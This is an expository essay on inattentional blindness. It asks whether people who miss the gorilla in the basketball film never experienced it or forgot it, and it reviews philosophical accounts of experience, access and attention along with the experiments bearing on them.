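# Awareness, Consciousness and Attention: What Inattentional Blindness and Memory Experiments Show

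## The questions and the terms

Inattentional blindness is the failure to report a clearly visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a short film and count the passes between basketball players while someone in a gorilla suit walks through the game. About half of them say afterwards that they noticed nothing unusual.

Psychologists and philosophers have offered three main explanations of such a miss. The viewers may never have experienced the gorilla, although its image fell on their retinas. They may have experienced it and forgotten it before anyone asked, a hypothesis called inattentional amnesia. Or they may have experienced it too weakly or indistinctly to report it. The name "inattentional blindness" implies that they had no experience of it, but researchers who doubt this also use the name, to mean only the failure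 to report.

*Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) draws a finer division. Suppose a driver pulls out in front of a motorcyclist. His visual system may have failed to register the motorcycle, or processed it without his consciously perceiving it, or his vision may have been so degraded that he saw only a smudge he did not recognise. These three errors are perceptual. The other three arise after the driver has seen the motorcycle. He may have forgotten it, had too little confidence in what he saw to act on it, or somehow failed to notice it, though philosophers dispute whether that last case is possible. Several of these errors can occur together, since poor vision is a good reason for low confidence. They also call for different remedies. Rehearsal may help a driver who forgets, but a driver who sees only a smudge needs the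 motorcyclist to wear something brighter.

### Experience and access

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for a person to be in it. The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, concedes that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples such as sights, smells and pains. A car horn on the left sounds slightly different from the same horn on the right, and that is a difference in experience. Besides experience, *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Attention* lists two other uses of the word "consciousness", being awake and having a mind. The people who missed the gorilla were conscious in both of those ways, so neither is at issue.

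Access is the availability of information for report, reasoning and flexible control of behaviour. Someone who sees that it is raining can say so, infer that the washing is getting wet, and go out to bring it in. In Block's account, someone has access to a content if it is ready for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. He does not treat the speech condition as necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access to what they see.

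The word "rational" in Block's notion of access excludes the correct guesses made in blindsight, a condition found in some people with damage to the primary visual cortex. They deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet when pressed they guess correctly whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block says there is no right or wrong in choosing this notion, since access comes in degrees and kinds. A looser notion would count the guesses as access. Experimenters face the same choice whenever they make people guess about an object those people deny having noticed.

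### Two meanings of "awareness"

Block describes a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. He says the person was "aware of the noise all along", although the noise became available for reasoning and report only at noon. Here "aware" means the person experienced the noise.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, reverses this usage. He keeps "consciousness" for experience and defines awareness as "direct availability for global control", which is a form of access. He quotes an interview in which the neuroscientist Christof Koch uses "awareness" in much the same way, after setting subjective feelings aside as perhaps beyond science. Koch's example is a man looking at a cappuccino, who can say that it is a cup with some liquid in it and will reach out and take it if someone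 offers it to him. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme uses the word in both senses. In *Separate neural definitions of visual consciousness and visual attention*, he distinguishes "phenomenal awareness", a form of seeing that does not depend on attention, from "access awareness", which requires attention and which a person can report.

Because the terms are used so loosely, people can contradict each other without disagreeing. Lamme accepts the sentence "There is no awareness without attention" if "awareness" means access, because on his account attention determines whether a person can report a sensory experience. He rejects it if "awareness" means experience, because he holds that attention does not determine whether the experience is there. Someone who asserts the sentence in the access sense and someone who denies it in the experience sense may therefore hold identical views about the brain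 and the mind. This is one way in which people who discuss consciousness are "frequently talking past each other", as Chalmers complained in 1995.

Defining the terms does not settle the whole dispute. Both parties can say what they mean and still disagree about whether viewers who could not report the gorilla experienced it. Chalmers's convention at least separates the two concepts, using "awareness" for access to a content and "experience" for phenomenal consciousness. Many experimenters do not follow it, so readers have to ask which of the two each result is meant to concern.

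### Attention and noticing

Attention is the selection of some of the available information for preferential processing. In Block's example, attending to the feel of the shirt on one's neck moves the sensation from the background to the foreground and so changes what one's experience is like. Block assumes that the sensation was already in the background. A sceptic would answer that there was no sensation until one attended to the shirt. Introspection cannot easily settle the matter, because checking for the sensation is a way of attending to it.

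Attention comes in several kinds. Rensink (2009), in *Attention*, separates focused attention, which acts on small regions or objects, from diffuse attention, which spreads over large areas. Other researchers contrast attention that people direct according to their goals with attention that a sudden event attracts. Experimenters seldom define attention by how it feels. Tsuchiya and van Boxtel (2013), in *Introduction to research topic*, observe that experimenters usually measure its effects as quicker reactions and better performance. They add that experimenters establish that someone is conscious of an object by combining the person's report with accuracy in forced choices, where the person must pick an answer even if it is a guess.

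Noticing something means registering that it is there, as shown by answering "yes" when asked. A proofreader who passes over a word printed twice in a row has looked at the repetition without noticing it. Noticing requires less than identifying. Rensink reports that observers in some experiments notice "something else" going on but cannot say what it is. Noticing also differs from attending, since a person can search a cluttered desk with full attention and still not notice the keys on it.

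Everyday speech hardly distinguishes between awareness, consciousness and attention. *Open and closed loops* begins with a theatregoer whose friend asks whether he noticed that the skull in *Hamlet* came from a sheep. He might reply that he did not pay attention to the skull, or that he did not consciously perceive the detail, and either answer would be acceptable.

### The stages of memory

For a fraction of a second after a display disappears, the visual system retains a great deal of detail about it. Psychologists call this brief sensory storage iconic memory. Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, describes it as a high-capacity store from which a selected part can pass into a more stable, low-capacity store that supports verbal report. This second store is working memory, which keeps information ready for use over seconds, as when someone remembers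 a phone number while dialling. A common estimate puts its capacity at about four items, although some researchers reject any fixed number.

Information that is to last longer needs a trace in long-term memory. Encoding is the formation of that trace at the time of perceiving. The new trace is fragile, and over the following hours and days it becomes more resistant to disturbance, a process known as consolidation. Retrieval brings the information back into use, often with the help of a cue: a person who cannot produce an actor's name may pick it out of a list at once. (Rensink also speaks of consolidating visual information, but he means a much quicker step that puts it into a form later processes can use.)

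A person may say "I didn't see anything" after a failure at any of these stages. When the question follows within seconds, slow consolidation can hardly be the cause, which leaves encoding, working memory and retrieval. A memory may be lost even in that time. Nartker and colleagues, in their account of failures to see, discuss a driving-simulator study in which drivers sometimes failed to report an oncoming motorcycle that they had looked at directly. These misses were correlated with the number of head movements the drivers made between looking and reporting. Interference from later glances would produce that correlation, but a failure to see the motorcycle in the first place would not obviously do so.

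Explicit memory is the kind a person can express by recalling or recognising something, while implicit memory appears only in behaviour. Block gives a laboratory example in which people count the vowels in a string of words. Afterwards they may neither recall nor recognise the words, and may do no better than chance when they guess which ones they saw. Yet if "reason" was among them, they are more likely to complete the stem "rea-" as "reason". So a person who sincerely reports remembering nothing may still retain a trace of a word, but the trace alone does not establish whether the person experienced the word at the time.

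### What the evidence has to settle

*Is access the same as experience?* Access and experience are different concepts, but a living person might never have one without the other. Phillips formulates the proposed link between them as the access hypothesis: a state is conscious only if its content is directly available to the person, without any further processing, for a wide range of tasks, such as reporting it, reasoning from it or acting on it. A stricter version would require the person to actually use the content, and a looser one would drop "directly". If a viewer could have reported the gorilla only after turning her attention to it, the information was at best indirectly available. On Phillips's wording she therefore did not experience the gorilla, but on the looser wording she may have. The hypothesis rules out experience without access, but for the two to be the same thing, there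 must also be no access without experience.

*Is attention necessary or sufficient for experience?* Attention is necessary if nobody experiences anything without attending to it, and sufficient if people experience whatever they attend to. Tsuchiya and van Boxtel collected 17 articles on attention and consciousness and found that the issue of necessity came up most often. Everyday cases against necessity include the edges of the visual field and a strong smell that nobody expected. A defender can always reply that a little diffuse attention was present, and Tsuchiya and van Boxtel point out that it seems impossible to remove a person's attention entirely. The claim is therefore testable only if its proponents say which kind of attention they mean and how much is needed.

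*Is attention necessary or sufficient for memory?* The answer may depend on the stage of memory, since attention could govern encoding during perception and matter again at retrieval. Tsuchiya and van Boxtel cite the philosopher Felipe De Brigard, who argues that attention directed inwards is necessary, though probably not sufficient, for consciously retrieving a memory. The answer may also differ between explicit memory and memory that appears only in behaviour. Lamme suggested in *Why visual attention and awareness are different* (2003) that the mechanisms of awareness overlap more with those of memory than with those of attention. If he is right, evidence about what people remember is more relevant to consciousness than it might seem.

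*Does experience do anything that unconscious processing cannot?* People who don't experience a stimulus usually lack access to it as well, so when they fail to use the information, either lack could be the cause. Block warns against crediting experience with the effects of access.

The answers to these questions depend on each other. If the viewers experienced the gorilla and then forgot it, the film is evidence that attention affects memory, but not that experience requires attention. If they never experienced it, the film supports the claim that experience requires attention, and the missing experience also explains why they don't remember the gorilla.

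### Why a report is hard to interpret

Experimenters generally have to ask people what they experienced. Rensink explains that in studies of inattentional blindness they have to wait until participants finish the main task, several seconds later, when participants may have forgotten what they noticed. Telling participants beforehand to respond as soon as something odd appears would make them expect it, and expectation sharply reduces the effect. Studies of change blindness, the failure to see a change in a picture or scene, mostly avoid this problem because participants know that a change is coming and can press a button within a few hundred milliseconds of seeing it.

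People's answers to the standard question, whether they noticed anything unusual, depend on more than memory. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) stress that any such question makes people set a criterion, meaning how much evidence they need to say "yes". They suggest several reasons why a participant might set it high. She may doubt that she saw anything, or that what she saw counts as unusual. She may fear being asked next what it was, or worry that a "yes" will look like admitting she neglected the task. Two people with the same faint impression of a shape can therefore give opposite answers, and the experimenter will record one as having noticed it and the other as blind to it. Because they answer afterwards, both may also have lost some of the information available when the shape appeared.

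An instant, perfectly candid report would remove the delay and the caution, but it would still be hard to tell experience from access. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes subjective report as the best route to a person's experience, and verbal reporting as a hallmark of access. Phillips concludes that whatever researchers take as a sign of experience, whether speech or deliberate action, is equally a sign of access, so the cases they start from presumably involve both or neither. A person who experienced the gorilla without having access to it would answer "no", just like a person who had no experience of it.

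## Conceptual arguments: are awareness and experience the same thing?

Since experience and access have the same outward signs, philosophers have tried to separate them by describing cases in which a person would have one without the other. A case that someone can coherently imagine is enough to show that "experience" and "access" are different concepts, but only a case that actually occurs would show that they refer to different things. Different concepts can refer to the same thing, as people discovered when they learnt that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus.

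Block gives several reasons for distinguishing experience from access. A state is an experience because of how it feels, but a person has access to it because of what it represents, since only something that represents the world can serve as a premise in reasoning. Access also depends on what the rest of the mind can do with a content at a given moment. Block compares such a content to his car, which is accessible to him now but won't be when his wife has it. A pain, by contrast, cannot lose its painful feel and remain a pain. Block assumes that experience is distinct from any function a state performs. Functionalists deny this, but he tries to frame his cases so that they can accept most of what he says.

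### Access without experience: superblindsight

A real blindsight patient guesses whether an X or an O is in the blind part of the visual field only when an experimenter offers the choice. Block imagines a patient who has learnt to prompt himself. This "superblindsighter" spontaneously says he knows there is a horizontal line in his blind field, although he doesn't see it. The knowledge just comes to him, as some people know the time without looking at a clock. He can reason from it, act on it and talk about it, so he has access to it. He also says there is nothing it is like to have this information, whereas there is something it is like to see a line in his good field. His thought about the line may well be conscious in both senses, but Block's claim is about the state of the visual system that produces the thought.

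Block followed promising leads but found nobody with superblindsight. One patient, known as GY, sometimes knows that a stimulus is present and says he does not see it, but he also seems to have some kind of sensation. Chalmers (1997), in *Availability*, therefore treats superblindsight as only a conceptual possibility, with no bearing on whether access and experience always occur together in actual people.

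A functionalist can object even to the conceptual point. The superblindsighter has less access to his blind field than sighted people have to what they see, so perhaps he lacks experience because he lacks enough access. Block accepts that there are grades of access and says he deliberately set his definition at a medium grade. Fully answering the objection would require a patient whose blind field worked exactly as well as sight. Block thinks such a person is possible, but others find the idea incoherent.

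We can also question whether to believe the patient when he denies having visual experience in his blind field. Superblindsight is persuasive partly because he gets so little information from that field. The more he can tell us about it, the less credible his denial becomes. If he could describe the typeface and colour of every word on a page, most people would conclude that he saw the page and was misdescribing his experience.

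### Experience without access: the drill at noon

Block's everyday example is a person who gains access to the noise of a pneumatic drill at noon but who, Block thinks, had already been experiencing it for some time. He relies on introspection, which he calls the first word about experience, though not the last. He prefers the drill to the more familiar example of a refrigerator whose hum people notice only when it stops, because he suspects people may get so used to the hum that they experience only the change. The same could be true of a drill, although a deafening noise is harder to get used to.

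Chalmers objects that the information about the noise was available all along and the person just hadn't accessed it. Block's own definition supports this reading, because it requires only that a content be ready for use. If a friend had asked at five to twelve whether it was noisy outside, the person would presumably have said yes at once. Block could answer that the information was only indirectly available, because the question would first have drawn the person's attention to the noise.

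Another objection is that the person's judgement at noon is about the past, and the brain may have registered the earlier noise without any experience of it. Once the information became available, the person would know that the drilling had been going on for some time and could easily mistake this knowledge for a memory of hearing it. Introspection at noon cannot rule this out. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, concludes that neither the drill nor superblindsight shows that experience and access can occur separately. On some readings, which Kobes calls "tendentious but not implausible", the two concepts refer to the same psychological phenomenon.

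Block grants that experience and access may turn out empirically to be much the same thing, but he says the drill example puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims they are. Someone who distrusts introspection need not accept even this modest conclusion.

### The fallacy in arguments from blindsight

Block mainly criticizes an argument about what consciousness is for. A thirsty blindsight patient does not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. (Block notes that these patients could not make out a glass there.) The patient's brain has some information about the glass, but the patient is not conscious of the glass and doesn't use the information. Several psychologists and philosophers inferred that consciousness serves to make information usable in reasoning and action. The psychologist Bernard Baars argued for eighteen functions of consciousness by similar reasoning.

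The patient lacks access to the glass as well as experience of it. The lack of access explains the failure to reach, because the information never arrived at the systems that control deliberate action. Anyone who concludes from this case that experience guides deliberate action has given experience a function that obviously belongs to access, without arguing for it. Block does not object to the hypothesis that patients lack access *because* they lack experience, but he calls it bold, and it needs evidence of its own.

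Block finds the same mistake in a discussion of epilepsy. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described patients who kept walking, driving or playing the piano mechanically during a seizure. The philosopher John Searle took them to be totally unconscious and inferred that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible and creative. The patients had clearly lost the ability to make new decisions, but one of them threaded his way through a crowd, and Block sees no reason to deny that he had visual experiences of the people he avoided.

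Even if researchers knew exactly what was missing, they could still be wrong about its function. Block imagines Martians who vaporise a drinking fountain in the Pentagon to find out what it does. The pipes spurt water, everyone comes out of their offices to look, and the Martians conclude that the fountain kept people in their offices.

Block thinks the original argument is partly right. Experience and access nearly always occur together, and this needs explaining. Experience might be a gateway through which information reaches reasoning, or a by-product of processing that would work the same way without it. Block argues against a third possibility, that experience and the mind's executive system are the same thing. He points out that solutions to hard problems often pop into one's head, so some high-level reasoning must have produced them without being experienced. But the person had no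 access to that reasoning either, so the example leaves open whether experience and access are identical.

### Correspondence and identity

Chalmers defines awareness as direct availability for global control, a notion he designed to match experience as closely as possible. It gives rationality a smaller role than Block's notion does, because he thinks impaired reasoning probably doesn't dim anyone's experience. The word "directly" excludes information that a person can retrieve only with some effort. Chalmers proposes to refine the definition when counterexamples arise. If patients have experiences under anaesthesia, for instance, he suggests that the information reached a place from which it could have guided behaviour if the control mechanisms had been running. This method may produce a precise account of what accompanies experience, but it also makes the correlation hard to refute, because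 the definition can be revised to fit each exception.

He also holds that awareness and experience correspond in structure. Experiences of colour vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and so form a three-dimensional space. The visual system also analyses light along three dimensions, and makes that information available for later processing. Every difference a person experiences between two colours corresponds to a difference in the information available to her. The layout of her visual field likewise corresponds to spatial information she can use. A scientist who knew all about this information could therefore work out a good deal about the structure of her experience.

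Two things can correspond perfectly without being the same, as the height of the mercury in a good thermometer corresponds to the temperature. Chalmers gives two main reasons to think awareness and experience are related this way. The first is that the structure of experience doesn't fully capture what experiences are like. It seems possible to imagine a person whose experiences of red and green are swapped while every relation of similarity and difference stays the same. The second is that one can imagine a "zombie", a physical duplicate of a person with all the same information available but no experience. He argues that if awareness were the same as experience, a zombie would be inconceivable.

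Some philosophers doubt that what people can conceive is a guide to what things are. People could once conceive of water without H₂O, even though water is H₂O. Block allows that there might be a similar discovery about experience. Chalmers replies that scientists do not identify two things without explaining how one amounts to the other. He adds that if awareness always accompanies experience, experience is not needed to explain anything, because any function someone assigned to it could belong to awareness instead. A philosopher who identifies experience with awareness would say that experience has all the functions of awareness.

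This metaphysical disagreement makes no difference to the gorilla, since experiments could at most test whether awareness and experience go together.

### Seeing the gorilla and seeing that it is there

Part of the disagreement about the gorilla may come from an ambiguity in the word "see". In *What We See*, the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes seeing an object from seeing a fact. Seeing a fact means coming to know it by sight. In his account, objects and their properties affect what an experience is like, but facts do not. For example, if a gardener and a friend look at a daffodil from the same angle, the gardener might see that it is a daffodil when the friend doesn't, even though the flower looks the same to both of them.

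Dretske uses this distinction to criticise a common description of change blindness. Suppose two pictures differ only in that one contains a tree, and someone looks back and forth between them and misses the difference. "The difference" can mean the fact that the pictures differ or the tree itself. Someone who fails to see *that* they differ may still have seen the tree.

A viewer who says she noticed nothing unusual in the basketball film likewise shows that she doesn't know a gorilla walked through it. She may still have seen the gorilla, as a dark figure among the players that she never singled out or wondered about. She would then have been aware of the gorilla but not aware that it was there. The distinction shows only that this is possible. It is equally possible that she wasn't aware of the gorilla at all, and the case for crediting her with an experience is weaker than in the example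 of the tree, because someone who missed the change may readily agree that she saw a tree, whereas the viewer denies having seen anything like a gorilla.

Dretske offers a test for whether someone sees an object that does not depend on what she believes about her own experience. If she directly sees, and so knows, that the object has some property, then she sees the object. He asks readers to glance at a row of thirteen grey balls. They can tell that each ball is grey, and they would immediately spot a black one, so he concludes that they see all thirteen. They may not notice that a similar row has only twelve. An observer who knows how many balls there are therefore knows something about their experience that they don't. The word "directly" rules out cases like learning from an icon that a phone battery is low, where a person sees the icon but not the battery.

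The knowledge may be tacit. Dretske had dinner with a friend and gave no thought to whether the friend was wearing a hat, but when a colleague asked the next day, he was certain the friend had not worn one. By the same reasoning, a viewer who did not notice the gorilla but later knew that a black figure had crossed the court would have seen it. Correct guesses would not be enough, because Dretske classes them with blindsight. Failing a test would not prove that she had no experience of the gorilla, since she might have forgotten it.

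Inattentional blindness can also be used to argue against Dretske. Engelhardt (2017) uses it to argue that people can see all the objects in a collection without seeing each member. On this view, someone could see the group of figures on the court without seeing the gorilla in it. The inference from the black ball to the grey ones is also open to doubt. A black ball would catch the eye, so the visual system must process every position in the row, but each grey ball may still not contribute to experience when nothing stands out.

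### Awareness of one's own states

Dretske allows that people can have experiences whose features they know nothing about. By contrast, David Rosenthal's *Two Concepts of Consciousness* starts from the principle that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it. Rosenthal denies that all mental states are conscious, because if they were conscious by nature, calling one conscious would be uninformative. He holds that a state becomes conscious when the person has a "higher-order thought" that she is in it. For example, someone looking at a book on a desk has a visual state that represents the book, and the state is conscious if she also has the thought that she is seeing it. This thought is usually not conscious itself. When it is, she is introspecting.

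The condition differs from access in Block's sense. A person needs information about a noise to reason about it, but she needn't think about her own hearing. Block himself distinguishes realising at noon that there has been a noise from realising that one has been experiencing it. Only the second is a thought of the kind that interests Rosenthal. If the person in Block's example had no such thought before noon, not even an unconscious one, he was not conscious of the drill on Rosenthal's principle. Similarly, a viewer's brain might represent the gorilla in detail without her consciously experiencing it.

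Ros Morales (2016), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Cognitive Access*, reviews two standard objections to Rosenthal's view. The first is that people do not seem to have a thought about their own mind whenever their foot hurts. Rosenthal can reply that these thoughts are generally unconscious, so nobody should expect to find them by introspection, though this also makes them hard to check for. The second is that some animals presumably cannot have such thoughts. Rosenthal answers that these animals are awake and conscious of the obstacles they avoid, but not conscious of their own mental states. Ros Morales finds this unconvincing because it would mean that the animals are not aware of their pains. Anyone who thinks dogs obviously feel pain has to say either that dogs have simple higher-order thoughts or that Rosenthal's principle is false.

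### Prinz: attention and availability to working memory

The philosopher Jesse Prinz ties experience to access without requiring any thought about oneself. His attended intermediate-level representation theory starts from the idea that vision works in stages. Early stages register edges and patches of light in small parts of the image. Intermediate stages combine them into whole shapes with surfaces, seen from a particular viewpoint. Late stages extract categories that hold across viewpoints, so a person can recognise the same chair from the front and the side.

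Prinz holds that experience matches the intermediate stage of vision. A chair looks like a solid object, not scattered edges, and it looks different as we walk round it, although its category stays the same. But intermediate-level representations also occur without experience, and he thinks attention is what makes them conscious. In the 2000 version of his theory, which Ros Morales summarises, a representation became conscious when late stages of vision sent a signal back to the intermediate stage. In the later version, attention changes how the visual system processes the representation. This change makes the representation available to working memory, and at that point the person experiences what it represents.

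Information can be available to working memory without being stored there. If experience required storage, people could experience only the few items that working memory can hold at once, and they could not experience shades of colour too fine for them to remember. Someone looking at a paint chart can see that two neighbouring reds differ, yet a moment later be unable to pick out the one she liked. On Prinz's theory, she experienced both precise shades, because both were available for storage, even if she stored only the fact that they were red.

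A lack of memory therefore doesn't prove a lack of experience. A viewer might attend to the gorilla for an instant, experience it, and never store it. But the theory does exclude experience of something wholly unattended, so it is incompatible with inattentional amnesia in the strict sense. Prinz uses "available" to mean that attention has already acted on the representation. It isn't enough that the viewer could have stored the gorilla if she had turned her attention to it, since that is true of almost anything on the screen. He therefore thinks that typical cases of inattentional blindness involve no experience.

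These cases are also part of the evidence for the theory. In The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests*, the philosopher Ian Phillips says supporters of several theories, including this one, have seized on such data to show that attention is the crucial ingredient. He thinks they are wrong. If many people who deny noticing something did experience it, Prinz loses some of his evidence, though he could still argue that they had given it a little attention.

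Kaldas (2019) argues in *Is Attention Both Necessary and Sufficient for Consciousness?* that people see far more detail at the centre of gaze than they can attend to with executive attention, the kind that working memory controls, and that contents can be conscious outside working memory. Prinz can accept the second claim, since he does not require storage. The first conflicts with his view only if no other kind of attention makes the extra detail available. Kaldas concedes that confirming this detail faces a serious obstacle, because people have to use executive attention to report what they experienced.

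### Two conditions instead of two types

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, propose replacing the division of consciousness into two types, experience and access, with two conditions that every conscious experience must meet. First, the brain has to process information in a format that could give it a distinctive feel, which they call potentially phenomenal content. Second, other systems must have access to this content, so that it can have at least a minimal influence on thought or behaviour. If either condition fails, the processing is unconscious. Superblindsight would then be unconscious because it lacks the right kind of content, and so would an artificial system that had access to its own internal states but no phenomenal content. The noise of the drill would have been unconscious until noon because nothing had accessed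 it.

Mudrik and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this are old. In replies to Block, Rosenthal wrote that experience always involves some cognitive access, and Baars equated the two. Unlike Baars, Mudrik and colleagues keep the conditions distinct. They also separate access from report. Language and memory limit what a person can report, so she may have access to more than she can put into words, but she can't experience more than she has access to.

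Some neuroscientific theories mainly explain how sensory areas organise content, while others explain how the rest of the brain gains access to it. If both conditions are necessary, these theories may describe different parts of one process. Mudrik and colleagues compare them to two theories of colour vision that scientists long treated as rivals before finding that each was right about a different stage. They recommend testing theories of content against each other, and theories of access against each other.

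Mudrik and colleagues insist that the change in definition is "not merely semantic". Researchers who accept it will design different experiments, but it is less clear that it settles what Block and his critics disagree about, which is whether the person in the noisy room experienced the drill at eleven o'clock. If "unconscious" means that there was nothing it was like to be in that state, Mudrik and colleagues are making a claim about what the person experienced before noon, and a new definition cannot establish it. If they mean only that researchers should reserve the word "conscious" for accessed content, Block can accept this and ask his question again in terms of experience. They count it as an advantage that scientists would no longer have to distinguish experience without access from unconscious processing, but the definition removes that difficulty only by putting both under one heading.

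A defender of Block can also explain why experience might come before access. Hill (2022), in *Perceptual experience*, treats experience as the intrinsic basis of access. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, which it has whether or not anyone drops it. Similarly, the experience of a face could consist in strong activity in the brain areas that process faces, and other systems could gain access to the face because of that activity. Hill also allows for unconscious phenomenology, which weaker activity in the same areas would produce. This resembles the potentially phenomenal content of Mudrik and colleagues, except that for Hill it becomes conscious through stronger activity rather than through access by another system. If Hill is right, an experience of the drill could have been complete before anything else in the brain used it.

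Mudrik and colleagues mention a possibility that would count against this reply. Access might feed back on the content and sharpen it, so that sensory processing would not reach its full form without access. They compare this to a nerve cell, in which a change in voltage opens channels in the membrane, which change the voltage further. Evidence of such a loop would give them a reason, beyond their definition, to deny that the person heard the drill before noon. They do not claim that the brain works like this, only that their framework allows it.

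## Reports after the event: blindness or forgetting?

The dispute about the drill depends on what one person remembers at noon. Inattentional blindness experiments test many people in a similar position with better control, because the experimenter knows exactly what appeared and for how long, and asks everyone the same questions. But the questions usually come after the object has gone, so the answers still depend on memory.

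### The founding experiments

The psychologists Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen (1975) used an angled, half-silvered mirror to superimpose two scenes. In one, two people played a hand-slapping game. In the other, three people passed a basketball. Participants followed one game, pressing a button at each slap or pass, and ignored the other. The last four trials included odd events. For instance, the hand-slappers stopped to shake hands, or the ball left the game and the players spent 20 seconds pretending to throw it. Only one of the 24 participants spontaneously mentioned the handshake, and nobody mentioned the missing ball. Simons and Chabris (1999) report in *Gorillas in our midst* that half the participants gave no sign of having seen any of the odd events.

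Neisser's group later superimposed two ball games and had a woman with an open umbrella walk through them for about four seconds. Of 28 people who were following one team's passes, six reported her. People who watched the film without a task always noticed her, so she was easy enough to see.

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock (1998), who coined the term "inattentional blindness", used brief, still displays instead. Participants judge which arm of a cross is longer. After a few trials, a small shape appears along with the cross, and the experimenter asks whether they saw anything else. *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* (Kreitz, Furley and colleagues, 2015) uses a modern version, in which the cross and the shape stay on the screen for a fifth of a second before a black-and-white pattern covers them to cut short any lingering image. The shape appears twice more.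 The second time, participants still judge the cross but know that something else may appear, so they can divide their attention. The third time, they ignore the cross and only look for the shape. Kreitz and colleagues discard the data of anyone who fails this last test, because they may have been unable to see the shape at all.

About a quarter of Mack and Rock's participants missed the shape when they were looking at the cross and the shape appeared slightly to one side. About three quarters missed it when the cross was to one side and the shape appeared exactly where they were looking. Most people noticed a smiley face or their own name, but not their name with one letter changed. Their visual systems must have processed the letters in some detail to tell the two names apart, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unattended objects get no processing.

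Simons and Chabris made 75-second films of basketball players in which a woman carrying an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked among the players for five seconds. In some films the figures were superimposed and half-transparent, as in Neisser's. In others a single camera filmed everyone together, so everyone looked solid. Each participant followed the team in white or the team in black, and counted either all its passes or, in a harder task, its bounce passes and aerial passes separately.

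Of the 192 participants, 46% missed the unexpected figure. More people missed it in the transparent version, but a third of those who saw the solid version also missed it. The harder counting task raised the proportion who missed it from 36% to 55%. In an additional film, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest. Half of the 12 viewers missed the gorilla.

Participants noticed the black gorilla far more often if they followed the team in black (58%) than the team in white (27%). Steven Most and colleagues (2001) tested this effect of similarity with shapes moving on a screen. People who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones were more likely to notice a dark grey intruder than a light grey one, and the reverse was true for people who tracked white shapes. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, report that about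 30% of participants missed a red cross among the black and white shapes, even though it was unique.

*The gorilla in the machine* (Belledonne and Yildirim, 2026) reproduces Most's pattern with a computer model. To save computation, the model represents each relevant object individually and merges the irrelevant ones into a rough summary. If a new object resembles the ignored ones, the summary already accounts for the signals it produces, so the model never represents it separately. If human vision works like this, someone following the white team may register some dark figures moving about without registering the gorilla separately. This would leave open whether she experiences the summary.

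### Radiologists and missing colours

Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. One set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Their expertise did not prevent them from missing something they had no reason to look for.

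Hults and colleagues count an overlooked object as a case of inattentional blindness only if the object is entirely unexpected, the main task does not involve detecting it, and the experimenter measures noticing directly. By this standard, each person can provide only one critical trial, because after the first question they know that something else may appear.

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, extended the research to the whole visual field. In their study, 160 people watched 360-degree films of real places in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. Their only task was to look around. In the fifth scene, the software gradually removed the colour from everything except a region around the person's gaze, which moved as they looked around, and left the rest grey for the last eight seconds.

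When the coloured region extended 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, about 10 centimetres at arm's length, nearly a third of participants noticed nothing odd. In everyday viewing, a circle of that size covers less than 5% of the visual field. When the region extended 32.5 degrees, 83% noticed nothing. The experimenters then put participants back in the scene and pointed out the grey, and all of them could see it. In a second experiment, 20 people watched for the loss of colour but still could not reliably detect it beyond about 37.5 degrees.

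Cohen and colleagues go further than their result when they conclude that people's sense of a rich, colourful visual world is largely incorrect. Participants failed to notice that the colour had gone, but on Dretske's distinction someone can see grey trees without seeing that the trees have turned grey. Alternatively, the brain may have filled in the missing colours from memory, so that the experience stayed colourful after the display lost its colour. The review *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* leaves open whether the brain does this continuously or only when the information becomes relevant.

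Poor peripheral colour vision is an unlikely explanation, since participants saw the grey as soon as they attended to it. In *What is visible across the visual field?*, Haun (2021) applied a detailed model of human colour and contrast sensitivity to natural scenes and found no large qualitative difference in colourfulness between the centre and the periphery. Cohen and colleagues admit that their method may be logically unable to separate a failure of awareness from a failure of memory. They favour a failure of awareness because it would surprise them if people saw such a drastic change and immediately forgot it.

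### Wolfe's argument for amnesia

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe (1999) proposed inattentional amnesia as an explanation of such misses. Without attention, information about an object may never enter durable memory, so people would deny having seen the gorilla even if they had experienced it. Ward and Scholl (2014), in *Inattentional blindness reflects limitations on perception, not memory*, point out that intuition can't settle whether people forget a gorilla within seconds, however strange that sounds, because people who instantly forgot such experiences would never notice the forgetting.

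Wolfe argued that telling people in advance to report anything odd at once does not solve the problem of forgetting, because it makes them attend to the object they are supposed to leave unattended. Experimenters therefore either ask too late, when people may have forgotten the object, or direct attention to it.

Block proposed a variant called inattentional inaccessibility, in which the viewer experiences the gorilla but inattention keeps the experience from reaching the systems that would store or report it. Amnesia implies that people could report the gorilla if they did so early enough, whereas inaccessibility implies that they could not report it even while it was on the screen. A failure to report the gorilla therefore cannot count against inaccessibility, and evidence for it has to come from other sources, such as brain recordings. Anyone who accepts the access hypothesis will reject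 inaccessibility from the start.

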